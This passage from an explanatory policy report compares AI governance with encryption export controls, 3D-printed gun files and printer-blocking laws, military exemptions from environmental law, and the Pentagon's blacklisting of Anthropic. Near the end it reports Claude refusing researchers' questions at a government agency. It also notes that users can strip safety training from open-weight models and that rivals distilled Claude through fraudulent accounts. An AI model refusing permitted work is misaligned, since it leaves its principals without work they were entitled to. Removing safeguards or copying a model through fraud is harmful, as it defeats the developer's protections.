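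He concludes that governments should be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Secrecy rules can help, but he argues that they are rarely enough alone. Even with nuclear weapons, governments concentrated on fissile material, tests and missiles, because a leaked secret can't be recovered. He also warns against policies that set national security against economic strength, as the encryption rules did.

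His warning about weights applies most clearly to open-weight models. A hosted model's developer is trying to keep the weights secret, which is different from stopping people abroad from copying something already public. But secrets can also leak, as happened with RC4, the encryption method in many of the 40-bit products, which was a company's trade secret until somebody posted it on the internet.

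Vermeer thinks the best precedent for AI depends on how the technology develops. If dangerous models continue to require scarce equipment, he thinks parts of the nuclear system, including an international agency, could work. If people can eventually build them cheaply on ordinary computers, he suggests looking to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on limits with the help of trusted institutions.

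That agreement worked in the 1970s, when researchers around the world paused some experiments until they had settled on safety rules. But they were a fairly small community who agreed about the risks of their work, and Vermeer says AI researchers disagree about theirs. Genetic engineering became harder to govern as more people and money entered the field. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, which his country's rules prohibited. Other researchers had known about the work and hadn't stopped him.

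## Can a dangerous design be controlled once it is a downloadable file?

A dangerous design can't be reliably controlled once it is a downloadable file, because a government can order the publisher to take it down but can't recall the copies people have already made. The United States tried to have the plans for a plastic pistol taken down in 2013, and 13 years later the publisher was still distributing gun files. In 2026, New York and California targeted the printers instead, with laws that would eventually require them to block the printing of guns. Neither requirement has taken effect, and both depend on technology that may not work. AI models are easier to control than gun files before release, because few organisations can train a leading one, but they are at least as hard to control afterwards.

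### The Liberator files

In May 2013, a Texas law student named Cody Wilson published computer files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Anyone with a *3D printer*, a machine that builds objects in layers from a digital design, could use the files to make one. The gun has no serial number, so police can't trace it.

Within days the State Department told Wilson's organisation, Defense Distributed, to remove the files. It reasoned that putting them online, where foreigners could download them, might amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies had reached file-sharing sites. The department was using the same munitions rules that had failed to keep PGP, the free encryption program, inside the country.

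Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015. The next year a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, declined to suspend the rules while the case continued. It reasoned that waiting would harm the publisher only until the case ended, whereas files published in the meantime would stay available for good even if the government won. AI developers face the same asymmetry, since they can delay publishing a model but can't take it back once it's out.

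The Trump administration settled the case in June 2018. It agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of the group's legal costs. The files went back online on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the government's change of policy.

In January 2020 the administration tried another way and moved most non-military guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's looser ones. After the states objected to the loss of control over gun files, Commerce kept a licence requirement for posting files online that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Another federal judge in Seattle blocked the transfer of the files to Commerce anyway. The Ninth Circuit lifted his order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision.

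None of this removed the files from circulation. Blackman and Flores (2026), Defense Distributed's lawyers, write in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court that millions of downloads followed the company's publications of 2012–13 and 2018. The figure covers all of the company's files, not just the Liberator.

### Does a gun file count as speech?

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing files for printing guns for people in the state. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, sold them by post on USB drives and memory cards. In November the state made it a crime to send anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law applies wherever the sender is, but it allows sending the instructions to registered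 or licensed manufacturers.

The company argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 12 February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a lower court's dismissal of the case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

The judges separated two questions that people often treat as one. A court first asks whether the First Amendment *covers* something and, if it does, whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. In encryption cases such as *Bernstein*, publishers had argued that code is speech, and in 2000 another appeals court accepted this for all source code in *Junger v. Daley*. That court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

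The Third Circuit rejected the comparison. Playing or composing music always expresses something, it reasoned, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. The opinion borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. Code therefore gets coverage only if the use that the law restricts communicates ideas. To decide that, a court should look at

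- the technical nature of the code, such as whether people can read it or only machines can
- how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything.

Suppose an engineer publishes a design with notes so that other engineers can criticise it, and a customer downloads the same design and sends it to a printer without opening it. Under this test, the engineer's use has a much better claim to coverage than the customer's, though the file is identical.

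Defense Distributed's complaint failed for two reasons. It listed various file types without explaining which of them the New Jersey law prohibited. One of its examples, a text file about federal firearms law, is plainly legal. The complaint also asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value "in the abstract", without describing what any file communicated or how people used it. The company had declined the lower court's offer to let it add those facts.

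The Third Circuit left open whether the First Amendment covers gun files and, if it does, whether New Jersey's law would survive. A publisher that described its files and their uses in more detail could still win.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April, which left the Supreme Court as the plaintiffs' remaining hope (Knapp, 2026, *Court affirms computer code used to 3D-print firearms isn’t automatically protected speech*). They petitioned it on 10 August. Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, and the code's function matters only when the government justifies the restriction. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the government doesn't have to justify anything until publishers prove that their code is expressive. The plaintiffs also ask the justices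 to settle a dispute over venue, because the Fifth Circuit thinks the case belongs in Texas.

New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Court then asked it to, which can happen at the request of a single justice, as Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26-184* (2026), the state filed its opposing brief on 25 November 2026. The docket did not yet show whether the Court would take the case.

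Even a win for Defense Distributed might not make it legal to distribute the files. In 2001 a third appeals court assumed that code for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the code did.

The Third Circuit's test is hard to apply to model weights. Most people download weights to run the model, not to learn ideas by reading billions of numbers, so a ban on publishing dangerous weights might avoid First Amendment scrutiny altogether. But some researchers study weights to find out how models work, and a publisher could argue that it was communicating with them. No appeals court appears to have decided the question.

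### Guns that arrive as a kit

Physical parts have been easier to regulate than files. Many *ghost guns* (privately made guns without serial numbers) came from kits that buyers could finish at home. In 2022 the Biden administration required sellers of many such kits to get licences, add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), finding that at least some kits and unfinished frames count as firearms under a 1968 law.

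That decision was about the wording of the 1968 law, so constitutional challenges were still possible. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas sided with Defense Distributed and ruled that the frame-or-receiver part of the rule was unconstitutional, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed ‘Ghost Gun’*. In September a judge in Delaware struck down that state's ban on unfinished frames and receivers, and Delaware has asked her to reconsider.

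Whatever the courts decide about it, the kit rule has a practical advantage over a rule about files. A kit seller needs stock, packaging and a way to take payment, and buyers have to come back when the stock runs out, while a file can be copied any number of times.

### From the file to the printer

New York's law regulates 3-D printers. In *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Barros Farrar describes this as tackling the problem at its source. The legislature passed the law as part of the state budget in May 2026, and Everytown for Gun Safety, in *New York Becomes First State to Require 3-D Printers be Equipped with* (2026), welcomed it as the first in the country. California's governor signed a similar law, AB 2047, on 26 September.

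Both laws describe software that checks each design before printing and stops the job if the design would produce a gun. The details below come from New York State's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* and the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the printer must refuse to make | Guns, unfinished frames or receivers, other major gun parts, and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun | Guns, and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun |
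| Machines covered | 3D printers, and machines that cut a shape from a digital design | 3D printers, except those used only for film and theatre props |
| Who decides whether it is feasible | A working group of experts | The state's justice department, after ASTM International publishes a standard |
| If it isn't feasible | No rules until the group decides that it is | The department can stop checking after 1 July 2029 |

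New York's working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns seized by police, which companies could use to train and test their software. The law forbids anyone with access from publishing the contents, but a leak would put a well-organised collection of gun files in circulation.

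California's law depends on ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards. From July 2027, the justice department must check every three months whether ASTM has written a standard for gun-blocking printers. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to publish its own requirements. Printers without the technology become illegal to sell a year after that. A standard published before the first check might not affect sales until mid-2030, and one published just before the 2029 deadline might not affect them until mid-2032.

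If ASTM never writes a standard, the California rule changes nothing. The Clean Air Act of 1970, by contrast, set limits before carmakers knew how to meet them. Committees of volunteers, many from the industries concerned, write ASTM's standards, and a printer company that dislikes the rule has little reason to hurry.

Some companies may have the opposite incentive. EFF worries that established manufacturers could use New York's working group to write standards that shut out new competitors and tie customers to approved software. It also complains that the group's findings don't need peer review, and that if experts show the technology is unworkable, they can only delay the mandate until somebody claims to have fixed the problem.

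California's law changed a lot before it was enacted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) examined an earlier draft in June that defined the detection algorithm as a software service that evaluates design files. The final law uses the term without defining it. The version that passed the Assembly by 58 votes to 19 set firm deadlines, including March 2029 for manufacturers to certify their printers, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The bill's opponents included the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, privacy groups, community workshops and aerospace companies.

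That version would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. The final law dropped that crime, although illegal gun printing is still punishable under other California laws. By contrast, removing the emission controls from a diesel truck is itself illegal.

### Would the blocking software work?

The technical case for it rests on existing tools that search for objects by shape. A manager at Physna, which makes such tools, said in the Los Angeles Times article *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* that the method is mature and ready for this use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said in the same article that his group supports the California and New York legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

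Software can look for gun designs in two ways. It can compare a file with a database of known designs, but TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* notes that somebody could avoid a match by changing the design. It can also use a trained model to judge whether an object looks like a gun part, but the model may reject harmless tubes, brackets and levers. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill that would criminalize bypassing mandated gun-blocking* adds that a thorough check might need more computing power than a home printer has. The printer would then have to send each design to a remote server, and a company with an unreleased product might reasonably object to that.

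False matches could be a serious problem even with accurate software, because so few print jobs involve guns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software catches 95 percent of gun designs and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else, and that one job in 10,000 is a gun part. In a million jobs, the software would stop 95 of the 100 gun parts along with 9,999 harmless jobs, or about 105 harmless jobs for every gun part stopped. Making it stricter would catch more of the remaining five gun parts but also block more harmless jobs.

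The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's classifiers, which is why the company worked so hard to reduce needless refusals. But Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own computers and can update them whenever a new attack appears, while the printer's filter would be in the home of the person it is meant to stop.

That person also wouldn't need to defeat the software, because printers without it are already common. The Los Angeles Times reports an estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide, some of which cost only a few hundred dollars. California's rule would cover sales, so people who already own a printer could keep using it unchanged, though they might not be able to resell it legally. A buyer could also order a printer without the software from a state that doesn't have the rule, much as Spokane's residents bought detergent in Idaho.

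The laws could still reduce casual gun-making. A teenager who downloads a design out of curiosity may give up if the printer blocks it, and older printers without the block will eventually break.

### What the ghost-gun figures can show

For 2017, police told federal authorities about roughly 1,600 privately made guns that they had recovered in crimes. For 2023, the number was nearly 27,500. These figures, from a Justice Department report cited by the Los Angeles Times, are the usual evidence that ghost guns are spreading. They are weaker evidence about 3D printing, because many of the guns came from kits and the report didn't give the number that were printed. The totals also depend on how often police recognise and report privately made guns, which they probably did more often as ghost guns got more attention.

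California has reported a decline in ghost-gun recoveries since 2021, while the national count rose from a little over 19,000 that year. California tightened its rules on unfinished frames in 2022 and sued kit sellers, so the difference may be a sign that controlling physical parts works. AB 2047 can't have caused it, because the governor signed that bill years later. The difference also doesn't show that controlling files works, since a fall in kit guns could hide a rise in printed ones.

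Supporters of the printer laws rely on Everytown's count of printed guns. A press release from the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026), cites Everytown's data from twenty cities as evidence of a growing threat. The data don't show printed guns' national share, but they do distinguish printed guns from kits, unlike the federal figures.

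Bauer-Kahan's office also cited a raid in Santa Rosa, where police found three printers and 167 guns. According to Tom's Hardware, 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. Those guns must once have had serial numbers, so most of them probably came from factories, and software in the printers would not have prevented their production.

Laws on the files have most clearly affected the best-known publisher, Defense Distributed. Since resuming publication in 2020, it has screened its website's visitors and excluded people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. This screening is real compliance, but it does nothing about copies elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured whether New Jersey has fewer printed guns as a result. A useful study would count printed guns separately from other guns, in states with and without such a law, for several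 years before and after it took effect, and would check that police hadn't changed how carefully they looked.

As with Spokane's detergent ban, even a modest reduction in printed guns may be worthwhile, because most gun crime involves one weapon at a time, so each gun prevented does some good. Police believe that whoever killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 probably used a printed gun.

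### How AI weights differ from a gun file

A competent designer with ordinary software can draw a gun part, so a government that shuts down one publisher will soon face another. Training a leading AI model takes far more resources. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run for V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, used about 2.8 million hours of chip time. It put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A large company can easily afford that but almost no individual can, and a regulator can find organisations able to pay it before they publish anything.

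A gun file is harder to use than an AI model, which helps with control. Blackman and Flores stress that their clients' files don't make anything by themselves, because somebody must supply the equipment, materials and judgement. Printing each gun also takes time. An AI model needs only a computer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, published in August 2025, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The full DeepSeek-R1 needs a server with several specialised chips, but people can rent one by the hour. Once it is running, the model can work on many tasks at once.

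New York and California hope to regulate the machine that makes the gun instead of the design file, but a similar approach would be harder for AI. Software can compare the shape of a gun design with known gun parts. The same model weights can help a student with chemistry homework or help somebody make a poison, so checking the model when it loads would reveal little about how it will be used. Someone would have to screen the requests and answers instead, on a computer whose owner can switch the screening off.

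The weights, or the abilities they contain, can spread in three ways.

#### Release

A developer may publish a model's weights. DeepSeek did this with R1 in January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter and sell it, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and a larger model under a similarly permissive licence that August. Users can remove the safety training from these and other open-weight models. If a developer later discovered a dangerous ability in such a model, it could delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but copies that users had already downloaded would remain, as they did when the State Department had the Liberator gun files taken down.

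#### Theft

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading hosted model's weights, but people have stolen other valuable AI secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account.

A large model's size makes it harder to smuggle out than a gun file. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Copying them over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 15 hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, copying them would take 62 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures for its most capable model at the time. It said the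 measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as well-resourced state agencies.

#### Distillation

A company can also copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Narrow skills can require very little training data. The reasoning model s1.1-32B, which lost so much accuracy in *Safety Tax*, had learned to reason from just 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. But it was already a capable chat model before this training, and a developer starting with a weak one would gain much less.

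Distillation also works on hosted models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is under 700 exchanges per account, which is not obviously more than a busy customer might make. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much the rivals' models improved as a result.

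A hosted model's developer can guard its weights and never publish them, but customers can still read the answers they buy, and a copier can train another model on those answers. The developer can look for suspicious accounts, hide the model's chain of thought and refuse to serve some customers, at the risk of turning away honest ones. Filters help with narrow dangers, since a model that won't discuss how to make chemical weapons gives a copier few answers on the subject to train on. They help much less with coding, planning and using tools, because customers pay for those abilities.

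## Does military value free an activity from safety and environmental law?

Military value can free an activity from safety and environmental law, but the American armed forces obeyed most of these laws for decades and seldom asked for exemptions. Government auditors couldn't confirm that compliance harmed combat readiness. Since 2025, the Trump administration has used national-security exemptions much more widely, mostly for civilian power stations, chemical plants and oil producers. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems. In 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to lift two limits on the use of Claude.

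### Exempting places, activities and products

A *national-security exemption* is a legal provision that frees an activity, product or site from a safety or environmental rule on grounds of defence or security. In the United States, military bases must normally meet the same pollution rules as private factories, but officials can suspend a rule case by case. GAO's *Military Training* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the terms. These are some of them:

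| Law | Who decides | Test | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 118 | The president | "Paramount interest of the United States" | 1 year, renewable |
| Hazardous-waste law (RCRA) | The president | "Paramount interest of the United States" | 1 year, renewable |
| Coastal Zone Management Act | The president | "Paramount interest of the United States" | None |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | The secretary of defense, after consulting another department | Necessary for national defence | 2 years, renewable |
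| Endangered Species Act | A committee of senior officials | Necessary for national security | None |

The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) points out that none of these laws gives criteria for meeting its test, so the decision-maker has wide discretion. The main checks are the time limits and, under the air and hazardous-waste laws, an annual report in which the president gives Congress his reasons.

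The Pentagon found this system burdensome because it trains constantly on hundreds of bases and would have to keep reapplying. In 2002, it asked Congress for standing exemptions from parts of six environmental laws. Congress granted three of them in the defence acts for 2003 and 2004:

- Military training may kill migratory birds incidentally. If it could significantly harm a whole population, the armed forces must work with the wildlife service on conservation measures.
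- The armed forces need stronger evidence of harm before an activity counts as harassing marine mammals, and the secretary of defense can exempt activities from the law altogether for up to two years at a time.
- A base with an approved wildlife plan that benefits an endangered species can avoid having its land designated as critical habitat. The species' other legal protections still apply.

Congress refused the other three, which concerned air pollution, hazardous waste and the clean-up of contaminated land. The Congressional Research Service reports that these met more opposition because they could endanger people's health.

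Some exemptions cover equipment instead. Section 118 of the Clean Air Act (*42 USC 7418*) lets the president exempt weapons, aircraft, vehicles and other property that are "uniquely military in nature". The president must reconsider the need for these exemptions every three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* adds that tactical vehicles don't have to take part in emission inspection programmes. EPA rules also exempt engines for combat equipment with features such as armour or permanently attached weapons.

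The engines are exempt for a practical reason. Overseas, the Army often runs its vehicles on jet fuel, which can contain up to 3,000 parts per million of sulphur, 200 times the American limit for road diesel. Sulphur ruins the catalysts in modern emission controls, so a truck that depended on them could break down in a war zone.

The European Union restricts lead, mercury and other hazardous substances in electronics, but exempts arms and other equipment that member states need for their security and that is intended for specifically military purposes. An office printer must still meet the limits even if an army buys it.

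### Did environmental law weaken the armed forces?

GAO's auditors found that the Pentagon had seldom requested case-by-case exemptions but received every one it requested. They visited 17 training sites and reviewed readiness data for 2006 and 2007 to see whether obeying the law had done any harm.

The military had cancelled, delayed or changed some exercises because of environmental rules. At Camp Pendleton in California, marines planted flags on the beach to represent foxholes because digging could damage habitat and cultural sites. Commanders at Fort Irwin had to plan exercises around areas set aside for desert tortoises. Some trainers told their troops to treat the closed areas as minefields or holy ground, which gave them practice at avoiding restricted areas.

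The readiness data didn't confirm that these restrictions had weakened combat units overall. But the data didn't rule out harm either, because the reporting system didn't systematically record how they affected training ranges, and the 17 sites weren't a representative sample. Still, the Pentagon had spent years asking for the three exemptions Congress refused, and GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't given one specific example of those laws hampering training.

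Planting a flag instead of digging carries a capability penalty, since it teaches a marine little about digging under pressure. But the penalty passes the buy-back test if the marines can travel to another range and dig there.

GAO found no cases in which the exemptions for birds and endangered species had harmed wildlife. It couldn't yet draw that conclusion about the marine-mammal exemption, which the Navy had used for sonar.

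### Sonar and whales

The Navy's warships look for submarines with mid-frequency active sonar, sending out pulses of sound and listening for echoes. Environmental groups blamed the sonar for whales and dolphins stranding on beaches. The Pentagon accepted that it might affect some species in some conditions, but said nobody knew whether it caused strandings.

The secretary of defense exempted the sonar from the marine-mammal law for six months in 2006 and for two years in 2007. Environmental groups challenged its use under other laws, and in January 2008 a federal court in California restricted a series of exercises. President Bush then exempted the exercises from the coastal law, and a White House council used emergency powers to approve an alternative to the usual environmental review. The restrictions stayed in place while the Navy appealed.

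The Supreme Court sided with the Navy in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). The Navy had accepted four of the lower court's six restrictions, including extra lookouts and a ban on using the sonar within 12 nautical miles of the coast. It contested the other two, which required it to switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to cut the sonar's power by about 75 percent when water conditions carried sound unusually far. The Court lifted both, finding that the public interest in realistic training outweighed the harm the environmental groups had alleged, but it added that military interests don't always prevail.

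The Navy therefore accepted restrictions that were mostly compliance costs, such as spending more effort looking for whales and training farther from shore. It fought the two that imposed the clearest capability penalties, because it was not willing to lose its sonar in the middle of a submarine hunt.

### The secret base at Groom Lake

In 1994, former workers at a secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, sued over hazardous waste. They claimed that burning it in the open had poisoned them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). One lawsuit accused the Air Force of breaking the hazardous-waste law, and another accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results.

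The Air Force invoked the *state secrets privilege*, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it could endanger national security. It refused to say whether there was hazardous waste at the base. The workers had to prove that there was, so they lost without a trial. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit upheld that result, reasoning that an adversary could piece together a secret from facts that look harmless on their own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the workers' appeal.

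The EPA inspected the base only after the workers had sued. A judge ruled that the agency had to publish its findings unless the president granted an exemption, and President Clinton granted one in 1995. The exemption covered only the disclosure of classified information. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said he hadn't intended to limit other legal requirements. The White House (2003) was still renewing the exemption eight years after he granted it.

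In principle, the base still had to handle its waste like any factory, but the public had no way to check whether it did. A government could apply safety rules to classified AI systems in the same way, leaving enforcement to a few officials with security clearances.

### The nuclear weapons plants

From the 1940s, the agencies that made American nuclear weapons also supervised safety and waste at their own plants. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act kept other regulators out, until a federal court ruled in 1984 that the hazardous-waste law applied to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. In 1989, the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver over suspected environmental crimes. The plant's contractor later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine.

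The Department of Energy now has to clean up these sites. Its estimate of the remaining cost rose from about $163 billion in 2011 to about $377 billion in 2018, even though it was spending billions on the work every year. The 2018 figure is about 18 times what all American factories spent to operate their pollution controls in 2005, without adjusting for inflation.

Outside regulation wouldn't have prevented all of this expense. Making plutonium produces radioactive waste under any rules, and much of the contamination dates from before modern environmental laws. Nobody seems to have calculated how much the plants would have saved by following ordinary standards once they existed. But self-regulation let the plants postpone the compliance cost of dealing with their waste, and taxpayers are now paying it.

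### Exempting civilian factories

In 2025, the government began using national security to excuse private companies from air pollution rules. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act limits toxic pollutants from *stationary sources*, such as factories and power stations. According to the EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*, the president can exempt a source for up to two years if

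- the technology needed to meet the standard isn't available, and
- the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States.

The president can extend an exemption and must report each one to Congress. No president had used the power before 2025, when the EPA set up an email address for requests and gave companies until 31 March to apply. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which opposes the exemptions, says more than 500 facilities were eligible to apply. Sowecke and Self (2025) describe in *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* how President Trump signed four proclamations on one day in July, granting two-year exemptions to plants in several industries.

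About 200 facilities, including 70 petrochemical plants in 17 states, have received exemptions from nine rules that the Biden administration had tightened, according to KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits*. The Biden EPA had estimated that its petrochemical rule would cut the number of people with an elevated cancer risk living near such plants by 96 percent. The rule also required manufacturers to measure pollutants at the edge of their property, so the exemptions delay both cleaner air and data on pollution.

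The White House argues that the rules did not account for practical difficulties and could have forced the owners of important plants to close them or to make huge investments that might not work. Ameren Missouri runs the Labadie coal plant, which emitted the fifth-most mercury of any American power station in 2024. The company told the government that meeting the 2027 deadline could threaten national security by making the St. Louis electricity grid less reliable, because its plants served a region with military facilities and defence suppliers. The owners of most large power stations could make a similar argument.

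Critics mainly dispute the condition about technology. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that equipment for controlling this pollution is already in wide use. Trade groups reply that some of the technology isn't available and that complying would cost tens of billions of dollars. FMMI, a copper company seeking an exemption for its smelter, argued that a technology isn't "available" if its cost is wildly out of proportion to its benefits.

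Courts haven't settled whether FMMI's reading is correct. If it is, companies could avoid high but ordinary compliance costs by using a provision written for cases where the required technology isn't available.

FMMI also argued that Congress, not the courts, should check the president's use of this power. Environmental and community groups have sued anyway, and the government is defending the exemptions in several cases. In *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, Buckley (2026), a former Justice Department lawyer who once defended EPA rules in court, sees the exemptions as part of a wider pattern of presidential overreach.

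The EPA first exempted Labadie and similar coal plants from the stricter mercury limits until July 2029, then repealed those limits.

### Oil and gas in the Gulf

A committee of senior officials can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act even if a species might die out as a result, which is why people call the committee the "God Squad". It normally has to weigh the project's benefits against the alternatives. But if the secretary of defense finds that an exemption is necessary for national security, the Act requires the committee to grant it.

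On 31 March 2026, the committee granted its first exemption on national-security grounds, for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. President Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, and his administration treats domestic oil and gas as a security matter. The Gulf is the only known home of Rice's whale, of which probably fewer than 100 survive.

In June, a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of how drilling affects endangered species, ruling that the exemption had made the case moot. Farah (2026) reports in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* that the environmental groups were still fighting the exemption itself in a Washington court.

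Presidents have also granted exemptions during lawsuits over military activities, as Clinton did for Groom Lake and Bush did for the Navy. In April 2026, Trump exempted Air Force jet training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from many Clean Water Act rules for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Presidential Determination to Support U.S. Air Force* (2026) said the exemption removed unnecessary obstacles to critical training. PRIA's *Jets Over Jets* says it covers operations already the subject of a lawsuit in Oregon. An AI developer that supplied the military might likewise ask for an exemption if it were losing a safety lawsuit.

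### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a much simpler exemption than the American environmental laws. Under Article 2(3), the Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. No official has to find that it is necessary, and it doesn't expire.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Under the Act's introductory text, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must meet the civilian rules, and so must a military system that somebody later uses for ordinary policing, even temporarily. For example, the Act doesn't cover software that picks out people in drone footage if the company that builds it sells it only to an army. If a city police force then used the same software to watch a football crowd, the Act would apply, and the police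 force would have to make sure that the system complied.

The exclusion therefore depends on a system's purpose, whereas the American engine exemption depends largely on physical features, such as a vehicle's armour. An inspector can see those features, but can't tell from a model's weights whether a hospital or an army is using the model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The AI Act lets armies use systems that break civilian rules, but a developer can still set its own limits in a contract, as Anthropic did when it sold Claude to the Pentagon.

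The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

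In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The designation lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and bar its contractors from using it in defence work. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government had never before publicly designated an American company under these laws, which were meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars.

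The government argued that Anthropic's limits left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. It said it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and hadn't given it a chance to respond. It sued in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
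|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

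The California judge found that the Pentagon could not point to a credible threat and was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The Washington court disagreed about the motive and also ruled that the broader law it was applying didn't require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reconciles the two decisions on that second point. The Washington court accepted that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory steps before imposing the designation, but held that this did not change the outcome.

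According to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing authorised military work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence for this fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

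The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals cited in the case.

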